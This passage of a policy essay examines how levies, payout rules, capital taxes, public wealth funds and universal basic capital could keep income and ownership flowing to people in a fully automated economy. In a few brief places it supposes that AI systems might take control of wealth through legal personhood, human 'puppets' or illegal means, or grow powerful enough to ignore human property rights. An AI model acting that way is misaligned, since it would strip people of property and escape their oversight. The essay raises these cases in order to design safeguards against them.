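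The best reply to post-growth economists is that an economy has to grow before it can provide much. If the machine economy stays at one machine, people never get more than one ration per period. If a fifth of the machines make rations and the rest build more machines, people get more than one ration per period from the sixth period on. O'Neill and colleagues themselves write that billions of people can't meet their essential needs, and many of those people would gain from faster production of housing, medicine and clean energy. The estimates of η also suggest that people well above subsistence still benefit from extra consumption, though nobody has tested this at the incomes an automated economy could provide.

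This reply weakens after the first few doublings. Binder's industrial explosion is an expansion of mines, power plants and factories, so the post-growth objection about energy and materials applies to it directly. And a growing economy helps the poor only if they receive some of the output. O'Neill and colleagues are less convincing about how an AI system would come to pursue growth. Companies pursue profit, and GDP growth is a by-product. An AI system that runs a company is therefore more likely to learn to raise the company's profit. That could also lead it to expand without regard for people, but a government wouldn't prevent this by dropping its GDP target.

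O'Neill and colleagues also suggest that advanced AI could allocate goods by need instead of by price, with citizens deciding between the options. Cheap computing would remove one old objection to planning, that the calculations are too hard. The planner would still have to find out what people need and use something like Kantorovich's shadow prices to decide how many engines to make.

Ruan would likewise keep prices and GDP only as partial signals and judge production by whether it gives people lasting abilities to live well. Ruan deliberately gives no formula for this standard, because people first have to decide whose lives count, how to share the gains and which losses no gain can offset. An AI system therefore couldn't maximize it directly. Citizens could use the standard to judge a plan after the fact, but whoever ran the economy would still need rules as definite as a minimum ration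 or a cap on machines.

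## Rules for owners and firms that keep income flowing to people

In a market economy, nobody sets an objective for production as a whole. Once wages are gone, people get income only from what they own, what firms pay them, and what governments collect and pass on. Machine-run firms that consume nothing accumulate wealth faster than people who spend part of theirs, so people's share of wealth shrinks unless some of it flows back to them. A small yearly payment is enough to stop the decline.

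### What a small levy does

Suppose all wealth earns the return r, people own a share h of it, and they spend a fraction c of their wealth each year. Machine-run firms own the rest and consume nothing, but each year they pay people a levy, a fraction τ (tau) of the firms' wealth. The firms' wealth then grows at the rate r − τ. People's wealth grows at r − c plus the levy, which adds τ(1 − h)/h for each unit they own. The human share stops changing when the two growth rates are equal:

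r − c + τ(1 − h)/h = r − τ, so h = τ/c.

A levy of 1 percent with spending of 3 percent holds the human share at one third. A smaller share rises toward that level because the levy is large compared with people's wealth, and a larger share falls toward it. The rate of return again doesn't affect the result. If the levy is at least as large as the fraction people spend, people eventually own nearly everything.

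With the levy, people's share changes slowly. Starting from 90 percent, it falls to 78 percent after 50 years, 62 percent after 100 and 40 percent after 200. Without the levy, it would be 67, 31 and 2 percent at the same points. If people started with only 5 percent, the levy would raise their share to about 25 percent in 50 years.

Once the share has settled, people as a group consume a fraction τ of all wealth each year, and total wealth grows at r − τ. A 1 percent levy therefore lowers growth by one percentage point compared with an economy where people consume nothing. The table shows the long-run position when the return is 59 percent. The last column compares the economy's size after ten years with its size if people had consumed nothing.

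| Levy | Human share if people spend 3% of their wealth | Human share if they spend 26% | Growth rate | Size after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 17% | 2% | 58.5% | 95% |
| 1% | 33% | 4% | 58% | 90% |
| 2% | 67% | 8% | 57% | 82% |

In the long run, people who spend faster own less of the economy's wealth without consuming more of it. Lower returns reduce their share just as extra spending does. If people's investments earned 10 percentage points less than those of machine-run firms, a 1 percent levy would hold the human share at only 8 percent, and keeping it at a third would require a 4.3 percent levy.

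### Compulsory payouts

In 1936 the US Congress taxed the profits that companies kept, at rates from 7 to 27 percent, to get them to pay out more to shareholders. The Senate Finance Committee's *Revenue Bill of 1936* (1936) explains that shareholders who could afford to leave profits inside a company escaped the surtaxes that others paid on their dividends, and that repeated attempts to stop this had failed. Businesses complained that the tax took money they needed for expansion, and Congress cut it sharply in 1938 and dropped it a year later.

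That tax was meant to reach rich shareholders, who owned the profits whether or not the company paid them out. It would do little about machine-run firms, because a firm whose shares all belong to other firms can pay out every dollar it earns without any person receiving one. A payout rule raises the human share only if it requires the money to reach people, and then it works the same way as the levy.

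Trammell and Patel note that the 5 percent payout rule for American foundations would do little to slow their growth at high returns. But people's long-run share of wealth depends on how the payout rate compares with the share of their wealth they spend each year, whatever the return. If every machine-run firm paid people 5 percent of its wealth a year and people spent 3 percent of theirs, people would eventually own nearly everything. If people spent 26 percent, they would eventually own about a fifth. The foundation rule is weak because a grant can go to another organization, which may also save most of it.

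Trammell and Patel also suggest a minimum spending rate for individuals, so that the thriftiest families' wealth can't outgrow everyone else's. Such a rule would backfire if machine-run firms were exempt, because people would spend faster while their competitors kept saving. They consider a maximum spending rate as well, to stop people from permanently running down their assets. That rule would protect the human share.

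The payout also depends on whether the rule takes a share of profit or of wealth. A fifth of profit is 1 percent of wealth when the return is 5 percent, but almost 12 percent when the return is 59 percent. A rule based on profit therefore gives people far more in a boom and slows growth more if they spend it. Firms can also lower their reported profit by claiming generous depreciation. Companies can easily escape either rule if it covers only those registered in one country, because they can register elsewhere without moving their machines.

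### Taxing consumption and capital

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public finance in the age of AI*, recommend different taxes for two stages of automation. As long as people are still the main consumers, they recommend that governments rely on a consumption tax. With a constant tax of 25 percent, $100 of wealth buys $80 worth of goods whenever its owner spends it, so the tax gives the owner no reason to spend sooner or later. It works like a single 20 percent tax on wages and existing wealth. Without wages, it taxes only existing wealth and needn't slow growth.

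A firm that never consumes pays no consumption tax, so the tax can move income from rich people to poor people but not from machine-run firms to people. Human owners who expect a lower rate later can also delay paying by delaying their consumption.

For the second stage, Korinek and Lockwood therefore propose taxing capital directly. In their model, an AI system owns all the capital, uses part of the output for its own purposes and reinvests the rest. Each year the government takes a fraction of the capital for people to consume. With logarithmic utility, the best fraction equals people's discount rate, as it does for Ramsey's planner. Korinek and Lockwood put that rate at around 4 percent a year. Capital that would otherwise grow by 20 percent a year then grows by about 15 percent.

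If η is 2 instead, the best rate is about 11 percent and growth falls to about 7 percent. At a return of 59 percent, the same formula gives a rate of about 22 percent.

People in this model own nothing and live entirely on the tax. Under the levy formula, people consume the same fraction of all wealth at a given rate, but they also keep a share of the capital. That share would matter greatly if a later government abolished the tax, because people who owned a third of the economy could live on their returns.

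The model also assumes the AI system invests the same fraction of its resources whatever the tax rate. Human owners might save less if taxed more, which would permanently slow an automated economy's growth. Trammell and Patel accept slower growth and favour a steep, progressive tax on capital because they see almost no other way to limit inequality.

The names of many proposed AI taxes don't make clear what is being taxed. Korinek and Lockwood point out that a tax on robots or computing hardware is a tax on capital, whereas a tax on tokens, the units of text that AI models process, is a consumption tax if only final users pay it. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, expect the token tax to lose its base under full automation, because software is easy to copy and the scarce machines that run it would eventually earn nearly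 all the income.

Today's corporate taxes would also need to change, because they let firms deduct wear and tear and interest payments. These deductions come close to exempting the ordinary return on capital, which a harvest tax would have to cover.

In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's layoff model, taxes on profit also don't affect how fast firms replace workers. In the earlier example with ten firms, replacing a worker leaves a firm $34 a day better off. A 50 percent profit tax cuts that gain to $17, so the firm still replaces the worker. Only a tax on each automated job changes the decision. In this example the tax would be $54 a day, which equals the sales that the other nine firms lose when one firm replaces a worker. It would help only during the transition, since afterwards there would be no jobs left to protect.

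Trammell and Patel note that taxing land and other natural resources neither shrinks their supply nor drives them abroad, but the tax can't raise more than the resources earn, currently about 5 percent of income. They consider that too little to contain inequality among people. It could still be enough to stabilize the human share. If resources earned 5 percent of income in an economy with a 59 percent return, taking a third of those earnings in tax would raise about 1 percent of all wealth each year. The government would have to separate the value of land from that of the buildings and irrigation on it. The tax would also support the human share only to the extent that machine-run firms owned the land.

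### Public funds

A public wealth fund owns shares on everyone's behalf and spends part of their value each year. In the levy formula, payments into the fund replace τ, and the fund's spending rule sets c.

Existing spending rules could give strange results in an automated economy. Norway's government aims to spend no more than the expected real return on its fund, which it puts at 3 percent a year. This keeps the fund's purchasing power constant. If the real return rose to 59 percent, the same rule would let the government spend 59 percent of the fund each year. The fund would then stay the same size in real terms, and its share of a fast-growing economy would halve about every 14 months.

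Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend from a state fund since 1982. Each year it draws up to 5 percent of the fund's average value over five earlier years. In an economy growing at 58 percent a year, that average would be about a quarter of the fund's latest value, so the draw would be only a little over 1 percent of it. A fund that paid out so little could hold a third of all wealth with yearly payments into it of 0.4 percent of all wealth.

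Oil paid for both funds, and oil stays in the ground if a company leaves. In *Silicon Valley Socialism*, the blogger Cameron (2026) objects that AI companies are very different from the industries behind such funds. AI companies can move, and one that leads today may be worth little in a few years. A fund could reduce the second risk by owning shares in all kinds of firms.

The largest current proposal, a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders, covers only AI. It would impose a one-time 50 percent tax on the stock of the biggest American AI companies and put the shares into a new fund (PYMNTS, *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public*, 2026). The fund would be worth around $7 trillion, and a first dividend of 5 percent would give each American about $1,000 (McNeal, *US senator thinks AI companies should be paying you thousands*, 2026). The plan also includes money for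 housing and other public needs (Roll Call, *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*, 2026).

Handing over shares doesn't shut down any factory or data centre, so it directly reduces growth only through what people spend. But a single transfer can't keep the public's stake from shrinking. A fund that spent 5 percent of its wealth a year would halve about every 14 years relative to firms that reinvested everything, and it would own nothing in companies founded later. Repeating the tax would solve this, but investors who expected more surprise taxes would build less. Korinek and Lockwood think such fears make surprise taxes on existing wealth impractical.

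A predictable yearly transfer of shares would avoid most of this problem. If every company issued 1 percent more shares each year and gave them to the fund, each would pay roughly a 1 percent levy without selling any machines, and no tax office would have to value those machines.

*Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (Syed, Akarma and colleagues, 2026) proposes a fund that receives both cash and shares. Firms that get major public grants, computing power or contracts would give the fund 1 to 5 percent of their equity. Firms would also pay a contribution on the value that AI agents and robots add. In one example, a delivery company adds $1 million of value in a month, of which $550,000 is attributed to machines in the accounts. After $50,000 of costs is deducted, a 12.6 percent rate on the remaining $500,000 raises $63,000. The fund gets $37,800 of this, and the rest lowers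 payroll taxes for the remaining workers.

The rate rises if a firm has replaced many workers and falls if it retrains them, so firms have an incentive to describe layoffs as retraining. It is also hard to tell how much value a machine adds when people and machines work together. Full automation would remove both difficulties, because there would be no workers and machines would add all the value.

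### Shares for everyone

Governments could instead give shares directly to individuals, an idea known as universal basic capital. Korinek and Lockwood see it as insurance, since the shares pay little if AI falls short of expectations and a great deal if it replaces most workers. The payments also rise automatically as companies grow. A basic income would do so only if a law linked it to profits, and Growiec and colleagues expect owners to lobby against such a law.

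Growiec and colleagues insist that people must not be able to sell these shares or accumulate more of them. Someone with no other income may have to sell, and if a machine-run firm buys the shares and the seller spends the money, people as a whole own less of the economy. A ban on sales would also have to cover loans against future dividends, since borrowers could spend that income early. The shares would have to include new companies too, or people would own a shrinking part of the economy as new firms replaced old ones.

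Redistributing income does much less to spread ownership than taxing wealth does. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) compares tax systems in a simulated economy. Taxes on wealth cut the Gini coefficient for wealth from about 0.63 to about 0.15, while an income tax that funds a basic income leaves it almost unchanged. The exact figures mean little because they depend on the simulation's assumptions about saving and investment, but the direction is what the ownership formula predicts, since people who spend all their income never acquire assets.

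### Requiring human beneficiaries

Some firms might have no one to give shares to, or might hide who controls them. Growiec and colleagues suggest that AI systems could gain control of wealth through legal personhood, human "puppets", or illegal means. Syed and colleagues propose giving every AI agent or robot above a certain size a digital record that names its legal owner. The owner would owe the taxes, and the machine would have no rights.

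A stricter law could refuse to recognize any company whose chain of owners doesn't end in living people or a public body. That would put the human ownership share at 100 percent on paper without moving any money, so the rule alone would barely slow growth. But it wouldn't guarantee anyone an income. Suppose two firms each own 90 percent of the other, and people own the remaining 10 percent of both. People are then the only final owners, but only a tenth of every dividend reaches them directly, while the rest goes back to the two firms. People also have only a tenth of the votes, so they can't replace managers who pay no dividends.

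When firms own each other, the law could cancel the votes they hold in one another and require payouts to people. Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, already bars a company from voting its own shares through a subsidiary it controls. It is harder to deal with owners who are paid a salary to sign whatever an AI system sends them, because they may have every legal right of an owner and never use those rights.

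Companies could register in a country with looser rules. A government could respond by barring companies without human beneficiaries from owning land, using its banks or selling to its residents. This would work as long as the companies needed something from the country that barred them.

### Whether countries would undercut one another

The strongest reason to expect competition to weaken these rules is that automated factories would have few ties to any place. Today a company may accept high taxes because a country has the skilled workers it needs. Trammell and Patel point out that robot factories could go almost anywhere, at least until natural resources ran short. An investor who can earn a 59 percent return in one country has no reason to accept 58 percent in another if everything else is the same.

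But other things are rarely equal. In the model of construction delays behind Binder's estimates, finishing every factory about two weeks sooner would raise growth by one percentage point. A country with quick permits or cheap electricity could therefore charge a 1 percent levy and still attract investors. It also wouldn't fall far behind a rival. If both countries started at the same size and the rival consumed nothing, the rival would be about 10 percent larger after ten years, compared with a 55-fold gap if one country consumes half its output.

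Evidence from existing wealth taxes also suggests that a small levy could work despite avoidance. Wossnig draws on studies in which each percentage point of tax leads owners to shelter about 0.75 percent of the taxable base and move about 2 percent of their wealth abroad. On those figures, a 1 percent levy would collect about 97 percent of what it would raise if nobody reacted. But these studies concern people, whose homes and families may discourage them from moving, so a machine-run firm might leave more readily.

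Higher rates would be much harder to keep. For an η of 2 and a return of 59 percent, Korinek and Lockwood's formula suggests taking 22 percent of capital each year. After a decade, a country that did so would be less than a tenth the size of a rival that took nothing. Agreements between countries could help. More than 130 countries agreed in 2021 on a minimum corporate tax of 15 percent, which would be almost 9 percent of wealth a year at the same return. American companies have since won an exemption from parts of it, so even a widely supported agreement may not bind the country with the most to lose.

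Many countries have a different problem, because the owners of the AI systems they use have always been abroad. Wossnig models a country that pays licence fees for foreign AI worth about an eighth of its output. In the model, foreigners end up owning around 70 percent of the country's capital, or nearly all of it if the fees grow with automation. Taxes on companies, robots and computing largely miss these fees, and a wealth tax on residents can't reach the foreign owners. Only a tax on the payment itself works, collected either when the money leaves the country or through a charge on digital sales.

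Governments can apply the same idea more widely. Growiec and colleagues mention a proposal to base companies' contributions to a public fund on their domestic sales, and Syed and colleagues would divide the tax base between countries according to where a company has its users, revenue and physical operations. Under either rule, a company would save nothing by moving its head office. The approach is weaker if firms sell mostly to other firms, because a company that needs no customers in a country can leave it. It would still need land and electricity somewhere, and the government there could tax both.

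### Who would enforce the rules

A government no longer funded by taxes on work would depend on the levy, so it would have strong reason to collect it but less reason to pass the money on. When oil revenue was low in 2016, Alaska's governor cut the dividend roughly in half, and the state's supreme court ruled the next year that residents had no automatic right to the full amount. Individually owned shares are somewhat safer, since millions of people would notice a missing dividend and each would have a claim in court. But a court can enforce that claim only if officials, and any machines that police the economy, obey its rulings.

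Trammell and Patel are fairly optimistic about redistribution as long as democracy lasts. Governments would no longer need to reward hard work, and voters tend to see inherited wealth as less deserved than wages. Growiec and colleagues stress that redistributive policies would be irrelevant, however taxes were designed, if AI systems became powerful enough to ignore human property rights.

The levy's start date matters more for politics than for the human share it eventually produces. A levy that began a century late would still eventually bring that share to one third. But by then people might do no necessary work and own very little, and they would be asking the owners of nearly everything to start paying them. Korinek and Lockwood recommend building up public and individual shareholdings early, while taxes on wages and consumption can still fund them.
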